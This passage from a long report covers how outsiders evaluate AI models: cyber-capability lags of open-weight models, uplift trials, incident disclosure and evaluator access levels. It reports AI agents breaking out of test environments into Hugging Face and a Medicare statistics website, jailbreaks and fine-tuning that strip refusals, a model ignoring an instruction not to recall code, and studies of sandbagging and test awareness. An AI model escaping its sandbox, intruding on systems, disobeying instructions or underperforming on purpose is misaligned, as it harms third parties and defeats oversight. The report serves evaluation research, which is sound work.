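The simplest advantage of open weights is that the model stays the same. The Chinese company Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3 in late August 2026, and within about two months at least four organisations had tested its hacking skills: CAISI (the American government's testing centre, since renamed CAISSI), Anthropic, the security research firm Irregular, and Japan's AI Safety Institute. If their results differ, the tasks, harness or hosting could be the cause, but testers who ran the published weights can rule out an unannounced update. The Japanese institute found that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as capable as its predecessor at developing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). Anyone with the hardware can repeat such a comparison years from now.

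Testers can also control the hosting. When CAISI (2026) evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, it ran the model on cloud GPUs with the developer's recommended settings. It then reproduced DeepSeek's own GPQA-Diamond result to check for the kind of fault that Epoch AI had found at commercial hosts. Controlling the hosting also kept CAISI's private questions from DeepSeek.

Researchers who have a model's weights can record the numbers it computes while producing an answer, or alter some of those numbers and see how the answer changes. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* notes that some safety research needs this access, including part of the institute's work on model transparency.

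Fine-tuning lets testers find out what a model could do after someone adapts it. Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*, reported that Anthropic's researchers altered GLM-5.3 to weaken its refusals and that it still performed most of its normal tasks. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, cite research in which users accidentally weakened a model's safety training through small changes that standard evaluations often missed. Results from testing the original weights may therefore not apply to the versions people use.

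Finally, no outside classifier comes between the tester and the model, so the scores aren't blended with another model's, as Fable 5's were. DeepSeek V4 Pro occasionally refused the British institute's tasks, but a few repeat attempts got past the refusals. A tester who runs the weights can also tell whether a behaviour comes from training or from a filter on the developer's website. This would be useful for studying political censorship, which CAISI measured in Kimi K2 Thinking, an earlier Moonshot model. The model agreed with about 26% of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points when asked in Chinese, and 7% in English.

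Even when developers release a model's weights, they often keep its training data private, so testers can't look up what the model has memorised. Irregular tested whether GLM-5.3 could find flaws in open-source code and found that code the model recalled from memory contributed to about 80% of the successful runs it examined, according to Qazinform's *Chinese AI model raises cybersecurity concerns in new tests*. In another test, Irregular told the model not to reproduce code from memory, but it repeatedly did so.

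Size is another obstacle. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro has roughly three trillion parameters. At one byte each, the weights alone would fill about three terabytes of memory, far more than most university groups have. Many outsiders will have to rent the model from a host and lose some of the control that made open weights attractive.

### CAISI's eight-month estimate

CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 on nine benchmarks in five areas: cybersecurity, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. Like Epoch AI, it estimated a single ability for each model, but its formula assumes that every task separates strong models from weak ones equally well. CAISI gave the five areas equal weight and reported ability on an Elo scale, where a 400-point lead means ten times the odds of success. V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. The 460-point gap multiplies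 the odds by 10^(460/400), or about 14, so on a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time.

CAISI concluded that V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which was eight months old. DeepSeek's own figures put it level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were only about two months old. CAISI's detailed results show why the two assessments differ.

| Benchmark | Area | Opus 4.6 (%) | V4 Pro (%) | V4 Pro's lead (points) |
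|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Cybersecurity | 46 | 32 | −14 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Software | 79 | 74 | −5 |
| PortBench (private) | Software | 60 | 44 | −16 |
| FrontierScience | Science | 72 | 74 | +2 |
| GPQA-Diamond | Science | 91 | 90 | −1 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (semi-private) | Abstract reasoning | 63 | 46 | −17 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | Mathematics | 92 | 97 | +5 |
| PUMaC 2024 | Mathematics | 95 | 96 | +1 |
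| SMT 2025 | Mathematics | 94 | 96 | +2 |

V4 Pro roughly matched Opus 4.6 on six of the nine tests and scored far lower on the other three. Two of those three use tasks that outsiders can't inspect. The third covers cybersecurity, and its score is partly an estimate because CAISI ran only some of the tasks and inferred the results for the rest.

Opus 4.6 leads by 7.7 points when the five areas are weighted equally. Removing the two private sets and weighting the remaining four areas equally reduces the lead to 4.0 points. About half of the gap therefore depends on tasks that readers cannot inspect, and most of the rest comes from the cybersecurity test.

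The private results may still be right. CAISI committed to its benchmarks before it saw the results, whereas DeepSeek chose which ones to report. A similar pattern had appeared on public tests. In CAISI's evaluation in late 2025, Kimi K2 Thinking nearly matched GPT-5 on MMLU-Pro, a broad exam (89.3% against 89.8%), but scored far lower on Cybench, a public set of hacking challenges (40.0% against 73.5%). Open models may do worse on private tests partly because they memorised public questions, but they also seem weaker at long tasks than at exams.

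CAISI's cost comparison is less reliable. It excluded American models that did significantly worse than V4 Pro on public benchmarks or cost significantly more per token, which left only GPT-5.4 mini. V4 Pro was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, ranging from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive. If public benchmarks overstate V4 Pro's ability, as CAISI's results suggest, this filter may have removed cheap American models that were just as good on other work. The comparison also counts only tasks that both models solved, so it omits the cost of failures.

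A different comparison model gives a very different result. On tasks that both models solved every time, the British institute put the cost per task at $12.50 for Claude Opus 4.5 and $0.28 for V4 Pro, making Opus about 45 times as expensive. For a buyer, the relevant comparison is between V4 Pro and the model they would otherwise use.

### Other estimates of the gap

The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* suggested that CAISI probably has its own political agenda. It said CAISI's chart showed a widening gap between American and Chinese models, while the Artificial Analysis index showed a fairly constant one. CAISI has an interest in American success, but it has also published results that favour Chinese developers. Its first evaluation of DeepSeek, in 2025, found the company's models behind American ones on cost as well as performance, but its 2026 evaluation found DeepSeek's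 V4 Pro cheaper than its closest American rival on most tests.

CAISI's next estimate, for GLM-5.2, was also lower. CAISI (2026) judged the model, released in June 2026, about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, which was six months older.

| Tester | Open model | Skills tested | Closed model it matched | Approximate lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | General | GPT-5 | 8 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | General | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
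| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Cybersecurity | Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| UK AISI | GLM-5.2 | Short cybersecurity tasks | Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| UK AISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Short cybersecurity tasks | Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| UK AISI | GLM-5.2 | Long simulated attack | Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |

These lags are roughly consistent with the 4.8 and 6 months that Cloutier and colleagues found for coding agents. Eight months is at the high end, but V4 Pro was not the best open model for long. There are too few figures, and they depend too much on the choice of tests, to tell whether the general gap is growing or shrinking.

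### Measuring hacking skills

The British institute based its estimate of four to seven months on two kinds of test. It gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, which range from problems for a data analyst to problems for a security expert with ten years' experience. It also ran the models ten times on The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a corporate network. The attack has 32 steps and would take an expert about 20 hours.

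On the long attack, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5. DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been at the frontier of hacking ability even at release. V4 Pro is therefore further behind on long attacks than the headline range. The institute treats these simulations as weaker evidence than the short tasks because there are fewer of them and a model that stalls might lack either hacking skill or the ability to plan.

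In earlier internal tests, the institute estimated the lag at six to ten months for models from January to September 2025, so the gap in cybersecurity has probably narrowed. The institute made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, and says this probably made them look slightly weaker than they are.

In July 2026, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* applied some of the same tests to Kimi K3, a newer Moonshot model. The assessment came out a week after Moonshot launched K3 and shortly before the planned release of the model's weights. UK AISI and CAISI could run only a selection of tests because of how K3 was hosted.

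| Test | Leading US models | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 76.2% | 32.2% | 24.4% |
| Average step reached in The Last Ones (of 32) | 28.5 | 17 | 11 |

The percentages come from The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, which took them from the institutes' charts. ExploitBench gives credit for progress towards an attack. Its highest level requires a model to run code of its choice on the target. K3 did not achieve this on any of the 41 flaws, while the leading American models achieved it on an average of 20.

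K3 completed the whole network attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best closed models had completed it in six and seven out of ten. One success in ten shows that K3 can complete the attack, but it is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. The simulated network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so K3 might be able to attack a small, badly protected company but not a bank.

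The institutes switched off the American models' outer safeguards for this comparison, and K3's own safeguards didn't stop it from attempting any of the attacks, so the table compares only capability. Someone with no special access may get more help from a weaker model that attempts an attack than from a stronger one that refuses.

### From open models to closed ones

A good test of an open model shows what anyone with enough hardware can now do. The open model can also stand in for closed models, which outsiders can't examine as freely, but only for older ones.

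These estimates, like the lags that Cloutier and colleagues measured, don't show how far ahead the newest closed models are. The British institute warned that its result did not predict whether open models would match the large jump in hacking skill that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April.

On ExploitBench, the open model GLM-5.3 roughly matched Mythos Preview within five months. In tests that Anthropic ran, GLM-5.3 built complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But OpenAI had by then reported a perfect ExploitBench score for GPT-6 Astra. In Irregular's tests of longer attacks, GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 scenarios at least once and Astra nine of ten, though the two sets of scenarios were not identical, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests,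 researchers say*. The article also reported an American government estimate that GLM-5.3 trailed by about four months.

The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) argued in a joint report with the Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party that officials can no longer assume Chinese models are safely six months behind in cybersecurity. The report is a political document that calls for an American alternative to Chinese models, but the measured lags support its argument about cybersecurity. They don't support the stronger claim that open models have caught up with the frontier.

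Inferring the abilities of future open models from closed ones is more useful than the reverse. If the lag of four to seven months held, open models would match Astra's hacking skills between January and April 2027. Defenders could reasonably plan on that, but a developer can choose to keep such skills out of an open model, and the lag may differ in biology or other fields.

Tests of open models reveal even less about closed models' safeguards. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of Anthropic's simulated tests but never worked on safeguarded Claude models. Anthropic was comparing its own product with a competitor's, so an independent replication would be useful. It is plausible that Claude's safeguards are harder to bypass, since Claude models can also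 have classifiers around them.

Testing an open model's resistance to jailbreaks also shows little about what a determined attacker could do with it. CAISI found GLM-5.2 potentially more resistant to jailbreaks than other Chinese open models, but noted in its full report that people who host such a model themselves can get around its safeguards. The result is still useful to a company that wants a well-behaved assistant.

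### Why release is permanent

When a test reveals a danger in a closed model, the developer can tighten the filters, suspend accounts or take the model offline, as happened to Fable 5 soon after its launch. Özcan and colleagues write that open weights have "no undo button". People can copy the files, run them on private machines and pass them on. The developer can publish a safer version but can't make people switch to it.

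The House committees add that companies adapt and rename models and build them into other products, and may not disclose where the models came from. A user who wants to remove a dangerous model may therefore struggle to find it.

The timing of the tests therefore matters far more than for a closed model. Z.ai warned in mid-August that GLM-5.3 was very good at finding and exploiting flaws, and delayed the weights by two weeks to test and strengthen its safety controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). CAISI published its assessment on September 17, Anthropic on September 29 and the Japanese institute on October 30. These assessments came too late to keep GLM-5.3 from attackers, though they can help defenders decide what to fix first and may influence the next release.

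Defenders also keep their copies of open models. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reported that when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, Hugging Face used open models in its investigation because the guardrails on closed models had misclassified its work as an attack. Partly for this reason, more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, signed a letter that month urging policymakers not to prohibit open weights. This is a good reason to give defenders capable models, but it doesn't show that every capable model should be open, since a developer could also give vetted defenders access to a closed one.

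Moonshot removed cybersecurity data from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro to reduce the danger of releasing its weights, which it planned to do by November 4. The model scored 81.0% on Moonshot's internal hacking benchmark, compared with 90.5% for a similar version without the precautions, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*. K3.1 Pro still outperformed its predecessor, and nobody outside the company had verified the figures. A thorough check before release would also have to test fine-tuned versions, because others could try to train the missing skills back in.

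## User studies, usage records and incident reports

Even a thorough test of a model by itself doesn't show how much it helps the people who use it. The model may add little for a beginner who doesn't know what to ask or an expert who doesn't need the help. Uplift is how much better people do at a task with a model than without it. Researchers measure it most directly with a randomised trial, which assigns people at random to work with or without the model. Records of everyday use and reports of accidents cover far more people, but outsiders see only part of this evidence.

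### Novices in a biology laboratory

By 2025, frontier models were outscoring experts on written tests of laboratory knowledge and troubleshooting. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether the models could help beginners do the physical work. They recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, with little laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use only the internet, with AI tools blocked.

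Both groups spent eight weeks of summer 2025 on five tasks that together model making a virus from a known genetic sequence. Nobody gave them protocols or showed them how to use the equipment, and the staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced them. The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks. Four people with models completed them (5.2%), compared with five who had only the internet (6.6%).

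This result doesn't establish whether the models helped or hindered novices. The success rate with models was 0.79 times the rate without them, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models could have cut a novice's chance of success to about a quarter of what it would otherwise have been, or more than doubled it. Only nine people finished, and one more success in the model group would have made the two rates almost equal.

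Hong and colleagues had planned for far more people to finish, about 19% without models and 40% with them. At the rates they observed, they calculate that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. A standard formula gives the number of people needed in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a rise from rate p₁ to rate p₂:

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

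For a rise from 6.6% to 13.2%, n is about 320, so the trial would have needed roughly four times as many participants.

The partial results are more favourable to the models. In cell culture, the task of keeping cells alive and growing, 68.8% of the model group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the other group, though the difference could be due to chance. The model group was also ahead at 21 of 22 intermediate steps, but these are not 22 separate pieces of evidence, because people who get through an early step are more likely to reach the later ones. When the researchers pooled all five tasks, they estimated that models made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They designed this analysis after low completion rates had weakened the planned one, so it deserves less weight.

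The chat logs show possible reasons why good exam results didn't carry over to practical work. Models often gave wrong DNA sequences and reagents for the cloning task, and novices had trouble getting accurate answers from them. Two fifths of the model group never uploaded a photograph. Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource, which makes sense for work that people learn by watching someone do it.

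The models were also old by the time the paper appeared in February 2026. Participants started with models such as Claude Opus 4 and o3, and had GPT-5 for only the last two weeks. Newer models may help more, as Anthropic's close call over Mythos 5 suggests. The trial is decent evidence that mid-2025 models didn't make this work easy for novices. It doesn't show how much current models would help, or how much models would help people with some training, and it didn't cover buying materials or setting up a laboratory. The participants also used models without safety classifiers, so ordinary customers might have got less help.

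### Contests of persuasion

Persuasion is easier to study because the outcome is what a person thinks or does after a conversation. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a model or a person who argued for it, and then rated their agreement again. A control group chatted about something non-political.

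| Human persuaders | AI's lead (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | 8.2 | 6.7 to 9.7 |
| 87 top performers in a persuasion tournament | 5.6 | 4.1 to 7.1 |
| 56 elite debaters | 4.6 | 3.1 to 6.1 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 5.9 | 4.3 to 7.5 |

The debaters included four world champions. They helped choose the topics, had three weeks' notice and paid research time, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Forty-three of them returned after practising against the AI that had beaten them, and they still trailed it by 4.1 points.

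The AI only tied with the coached debaters when the researchers made it write about as briefly and slowly as a debater, roughly 50 words every minute and a half. This limit cut its checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and participants were poor at noticing false ones. Hackenburg and colleagues can't say exactly why more claims persuade more people, but the tie is good evidence that much of the AI's advantage comes from volume rather than special rhetorical skill.

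In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Those who talked with Claude Opus 4.6 gave 21 pence more on average than the control group, and those who talked with a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity gave 7 pence more.

Most of the effect on opinions faded. When the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, typically ten months after the conversation, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. Neither the AI nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect on a new donation decision after four and a half months. The results also don't translate directly into votes, because the participants were paid volunteers and the conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes. Most voters would probably not spend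 that long arguing with a campaign's chatbot.

### What trials add, and what they cost

A trial with a comparison group shows what people can do without the model. A benchmark can grade a model's laboratory advice or count its arguments, but neither it nor a reviewer's impression shows this. The comparison matters more for risk than the quality of the answers, because even perfect instructions add little if the same ones are on YouTube.

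The two trials also show that benchmark scores have no fixed relationship to effects on people. Models that beat experts on biology exams gave novices at most modest help with laboratory work, while publicly available models were more persuasive than champion debaters. This difference is plausible because a written argument is entirely text, while text is only a small part of laboratory work.

Trials take a lot of time, however. Hong and colleagues' participants attended an average of 37 four-hour sessions each, for a total of more than 22,000 hours, and the paper came out six months after the last session. Developers can release several models in that time. If newer models help more, a trial's estimate of uplift will usually be too low for the models available when the results are published.

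Researchers could reduce the cost by measuring how far people get instead of only whether they finish, as Hong and colleagues recommend. They could also repeat the same trial every year or so and use cheap benchmarks to track models in between. A sharp rise in benchmark scores would be a reason to run the next trial sooner.

### What companies record and what they publish

Companies that host their own models can study millions of real conversations without recruiting participants. Partnership on AI's *Documenting the Impacts of Foundation Models*, guidance from a non-profit that works with AI companies, lists information that hosting companies could share, including how people use the models in different countries and sectors, how long they spend chatting, and any safety incidents and rule violations.

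AI providers have published the more flattering part of their information on use and harm. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) reviewed more than 150 papers, articles, websites and reports to assess 13 providers. It concludes that the public has more information than ever about how people use AI and what it might do to jobs, but doesn't know how common harms or serious incidents are. Providers report AI-generated or uploaded images of child sexual abuse, but the prevalence of other misuse remains unknown. The report found that the leading companies had made moderate progress in a year on reporting incidents and violations, and that the rest had made limited progress.

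The companies' incentives probably explain part of this, since a chart of popular uses advertises the product and a count of harmful uses invites lawsuits and questions. Harm is also harder to count, because a company has to decide what qualifies and then find it among harmless requests that look similar. Outsiders can't tell which explanation applies to a given gap. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that transparency about foundation models declined in 2025 after improving the year before.

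*Report on foundation model impacts released* (Smith, 2026) names the 13 providers, which include DeepSeek and Alibaba but not xAI, Moonshot or Z.ai. For models with open weights, a developer's own records would be incomplete anyway, because the developer can't see what people do with copies on their own machines.

### More code, slightly more software

Outsiders can learn something about how people use AI from the work they produce. *Who is using AI to code?* (Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues, 2025) trained software to recognise AI-written functions in more than 30 million public changes to code on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share projects. It estimated that AI wrote 29% of American developers' Python functions. The method needs no company's permission, but it depends on how well the software recognises AI-written code, and it can't cover private projects.

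In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) learned more by combining public GitHub data with internal Microsoft records showing when developers started using particular AI tools. They compared more than 100,000 developers, before and after adopting each tool, with similar developers from a year earlier. The three generations of tools were autocomplete, agents that work alongside the programmer, and agents that work alone. The table gives the estimated output of developers who had adopted all three, relative to what they would have produced without them.

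| Measure | Relative output |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests (proposals to merge changes) | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Commits rose by 180% and releases by 30%. Lines of code alone would have suggested a much larger change in output than releases did, though counting only releases would have missed most of the change in how programmers work.

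Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern with bottlenecks. People still have to review code and decide what to release, and extra code is worth little without that effort. The researchers estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, which means that AI output is a poor substitute for human effort at the next stage. If the two inputs start at 1 and have equal weight (an assumption made here only for illustration), the output of one stage is:

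output = (½ × code⁻³ + ½ × human effort⁻³)^(−1/3)

The exponent comes from (0.25 − 1) / 0.25 = −3. Doubling the code raises output by 21%, and an unlimited amount of code raises it by only 26%.

The developers weren't randomly assigned to use the tools, so some may have adopted one just as they were about to take on more work. The researchers matched people on their activity over the previous 12 weeks and found no such jump when they repeated the analysis with tools that don't use AI, which makes that explanation less likely. They couldn't measure the quality of the software directly, and the data leave out most software that companies write for internal use.

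They also checked public data from four app marketplaces. The number of new apps had risen overall since mid-2025, though hardly at all on one marketplace. But people's total use of new apps in the apps' first three months had not risen on any of the four. The apps may be poor, or users may need more time to find them.

The novices in Hong and colleagues' study also made clearer gains on the early steps than on the finished result. Two studies in such different fields can't establish a general rule, and better models could remove some of the bottlenecks. But anyone who forecasts harm from a measured gain in one step should check which later steps still depend on people.

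### Two breaches and when people learned of them

Trials and usage studies are poor at detecting rare events, so outsiders mostly have to rely on incident reports to learn about them. Two cases from 2026 have unusually well-documented timelines. Both happened during OpenAI's own tests, so nobody testing the company's public products could have observed them.

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, reported that the company's own monitoring had caught an autonomous AI agent system, but that the company didn't know which model was behind it. According to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026), OpenAI asked Hugging Face that same day whether Hugging Face had been affected. OpenAI didn't realise that its own agents were responsible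 until July 20, when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials and heard that Hugging Face had already done so.

In the other breach, on June 19, Australian time, an agent that OpenAI had asked to research medical spending got past the restrictions on a government website for Medicare statistics. It reached some non-public files, but OpenAI found no evidence that it had accessed patient records. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* uses government documents to reconstruct what followed. OpenAI had recorded the breach internally by August 12, and on September 10 it emailed an inbox where the public can report security flaws. Staff read the email the next day, and the prime minister's office heard about the breach on September 19.

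| | Hugging Face | Medicare statistics website |
|---|---|---|
| Breach began | About July 11 | June 19 |
| Who noticed first | Hugging Face, within days | OpenAI, by August 12 |
| OpenAI told the victim | July 20 or 21 | September 10 |
| Public learned of the breach | July 16 | September 24 |
| Public learned that OpenAI's agents did it | July 21 | September 24 |
| Detailed account published | August 26 | November 23 |

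The public therefore learned of the first breach within a week and of the second after 97 days. OpenAI took up to 54 days to find the second breach and another 29 to tell the agency, and the government took 14 more to tell the public. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long'* reported that OpenAI attributed its delay after August 12 to "validating and investigating the facts". Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, later told a parliamentary inquiry that the company should have informed those affected much sooner.

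Kwon also agreed that the breach might never have become public without OpenAI's email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. The email resulted from a review that OpenAI started after the attack on Hugging Face, so Australians might still not know about the June breach if Hugging Face had not caught the intruders in July.

Only OpenAI could see the earlier signs of the breach. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reported that in late May an internal team saw models reaching the open internet from their closed test environment, and that an alert in June didn't stop the evaluation. Outsiders learned this on August 26, when OpenAI and two independent research organisations published their reports (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*).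 A month earlier, Fortune (2026) had reported that AI executives were demanding more details, and OpenAI had promised a technical report without giving a date.

### Why incidents don't give a rate

A confirmed incident, like a user's anecdote, shows only that something is possible. After July, it was clear that agents in a test can break out of it. Working out how often they do requires both the number of incidents and the number of occasions on which one could have happened.

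Public databases usually count incidents but not how much people used AI. The AI Incident Database recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024, according to Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it*. If people used AI twice as much in 2025, incidents per use fell despite this 55% rise. The totals also depend heavily on what each database counts as an incident. A separate OECD monitor recorded 435 incidents in a single month at the start of 2026, more than the AI Incident Database recorded in all of 2025.

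The reported incidents are also only a fraction of the real ones, and outsiders don't know what fraction. Ten public incidents would mean 20 real ones if half become public, and 1,000 if one in a hundred does. The fraction probably also differs by type of incident, because an attack with thousands of actions, like the one on Hugging Face, is much easier to notice than an agent that reads a few files on an old statistics website.

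OpenAI has better numbers than anyone outside the company, but even those don't give a reliable incident rate. Its review covered billions of agent runs, and it has informed more than 100 organisations of incidents, which works out to fewer than one organisation per ten million runs. But the review was still going on, at a cost of more than $500,000 a day, and one organisation may have had several incidents. Many of the runs presumably gave the agent no chance to break into anything. The figure also comes from OpenAI's tests and training, where agents may have fewer safeguards and harder tasks than they do when customers use them.

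Disclosure dates can mislead too. In the weeks after the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic and Meta also reported that their models had hacked real systems during tests (Axios, *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, 2026). A chart of such hacks by disclosure date would show a sudden surge, but part of the surge may have come from companies starting to look for hacks or deciding to disclose them. At the Australian inquiry, Anthropic said it wasn't aware of any incidents involving the country's government websites. How reassuring that is depends on how thoroughly Anthropic searched, which outsiders can't check.

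Australia is considering whether to make companies report such incidents, but a company can report only what it has found. Organisations also have records of agents' visits to their systems, which they can examine without a developer's permission. Hugging Face reconstructed the intrusion into its systems from more than 17,000 logged events before it knew whose agents had caused them. If many website operators searched their logs for the same kinds of activity and published what they found and how much traffic they had checked, outsiders could roughly estimate how common it is without relying on the developers.

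## What testers with privileged access find in addition

A website operator can publish its own logs without asking anyone, but most of the evidence about how a company trained, tested and used a model before release stays inside that company. A few outside testers see part of this evidence under conditions the company sets, so readers of their reports have to judge those conditions as well as the findings.

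### Three levels of access

Charnock and colleagues distinguish three things a developer can give an outside tester: access to the model, information about it, and time. Model access can be black-box, grey-box or white-box. The information covers training data, how the developer runs the model, internal test results and safeguards. They combine these into three access levels, each including everything in the level before it.

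| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time | Suited to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box, with reasoning traces, a helpful-only version and classifiers that can be switched off | Topics in the training data, standing instructions, the company's assertions about its own tests, design and performance of safety filters | At least 20 business days | Minor updates and low-risk models |
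| AL2 | Grey-box, with fine-tuning and log-probabilities | Tool settings, detailed methods of internal tests | At least 20 business days | Large jumps in ability |
| AL3 | White-box, with activations and direct access to classifiers | Detailed contents of datasets, full internal reports and transcripts | More than 20 business days | Models whose release depends on the result |

A helpful-only model is a version trained to assist without refusing. Log-probabilities show how likely the model was to write each possible next token, and activations are the numbers the model computes while producing an answer.

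Even AL1, whose 20 days come from the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, is more than many testers have had. In 2025, Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Charnock and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that no company appeared to have given evaluators more than 20 days or let them try white-box methods on a closed model. They thought developers could already offer AL2 without much risk.

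The levels don't cover who decides what a tester may publish. By the end of 2026, people were arguing about that almost as much as about access.

### Which errors each kind of access reduces

Most extra access reduces false negatives, in which a model has a dangerous ability but the test misses it.

| Extra access | Error it reduces |
|---|---|
| Classifiers switched off | Mistaking a blocked request for an inability |
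| Helpful-only model | Mistaking a refusal for an inability |
| Reasoning traces | Missing deliberate underperformance, cheating, or good behaviour that depends on the model noticing a test |
| Log-probabilities | Missing rare answers, or reading random variation as a real difference |
| Activations | Missing signs of deception or test awareness that the model doesn't write down |
| Fine-tuning | Missing abilities that a little more training would bring out |
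| Documents | Misreading one's own results, or accepting the company's claims unchecked |
| Longer test period | Giving up before the prompts and harness work well, or keeping faulty runs |

The kinds of access in the first two rows would have solved the problem of Fable 5's blocked tests. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) reports that outside organisations tested its models with and without safeguards for cybersecurity and biology. Biology experts also tried their own scenarios on helpful-only versions of GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent, and rated how much the models would help a novice. These ratings are only expert opinion, but they would have been harder to get from the public product, which would probably have refused many of the questions.

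Log-probabilities help most with rare behaviour. Suppose a model gives a certain dangerous answer once in 10,000 attempts. The chance that a tester who asks 1,000 times never sees it is:

(1 − 0.0001)^1000 ≈ 0.90

With log-probabilities, the tester can calculate the chance of that answer without waiting for it to appear:

log P(answer) = log P(first token) + log P(second token, given the first) + …

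This gives the probability of one exact wording, but a dangerous answer can be worded in many ways. It is also less useful for models that write long reasoning before answering, because the answer's probability depends on the reasoning the model happened to write.

Fine-tuning can require more computing infrastructure than most outsiders have. To learn the worst that someone could do with the open model gpt-oss, OpenAI fine-tuned the model for harmful uses itself and asked outside assessors to review the method. OpenAI changed the process in response to their comments. Reviewing a method takes fewer resources than repeating the experiment, but a reviewer can miss mistakes in how the company ran the experiment.

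A team that has two days to redo its main tests will probably not invent new ones. METR faced that schedule when it tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model. It received an early version on November 4, 2025, and the final one three days later. On November 12, OpenAI warned that a bug might have affected the results and said METR should ideally rerun its evaluations. METR sent OpenAI a draft report two days later.

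### When a model notices the test

Evaluation awareness refers to signs that a model recognises it is being tested. Sandbagging is deliberately underperforming on a test. Both are hard to detect from answers alone, since a model that hides an ability gives the same wrong answer as a model that lacks it.

Apollo Research tested GPT-5.5 for sandbagging by suggesting to it that high scores might lead OpenAI to remove its knowledge or block its release. OpenAI reported that the model still scored 100% on two sets of questions and 99.6% on another task. A tester who saw only the answers would have found no sign of a problem.

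Apollo could also read the reasoning traces. It found moderate or stronger signs that the model recognised a test of its alignment in 52% of the samples with the threat and in none of the comparison samples. The correct answers may therefore show how GPT-5.5 behaves when it suspects a test, which is weaker evidence of how it behaves otherwise. The difference also suggests that the threat itself alerted the model to the test, so a more natural set-up might work better.

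The other 48% of samples are somewhat reassuring. Nearly all the answers were correct, so the model must also have answered correctly when its reasoning showed no sign that it had recognised the test. But it may have recognised the test without writing so. Examining its activations might help detect this, since researchers have used activations to look for sandbagging in open models.

METR looked for sandbagging in GPT-5.1-Codex-Max too. It ran an automated monitor over the reasoning from 51 test runs, and the monitor flagged seven. People read those seven and judged them all to be false alarms. The monitor had earlier caught 79% of artificial examples of sandbagging. If it caught real cases equally often, the highest sandbagging rate r that is reasonably compatible with finding none is given by:

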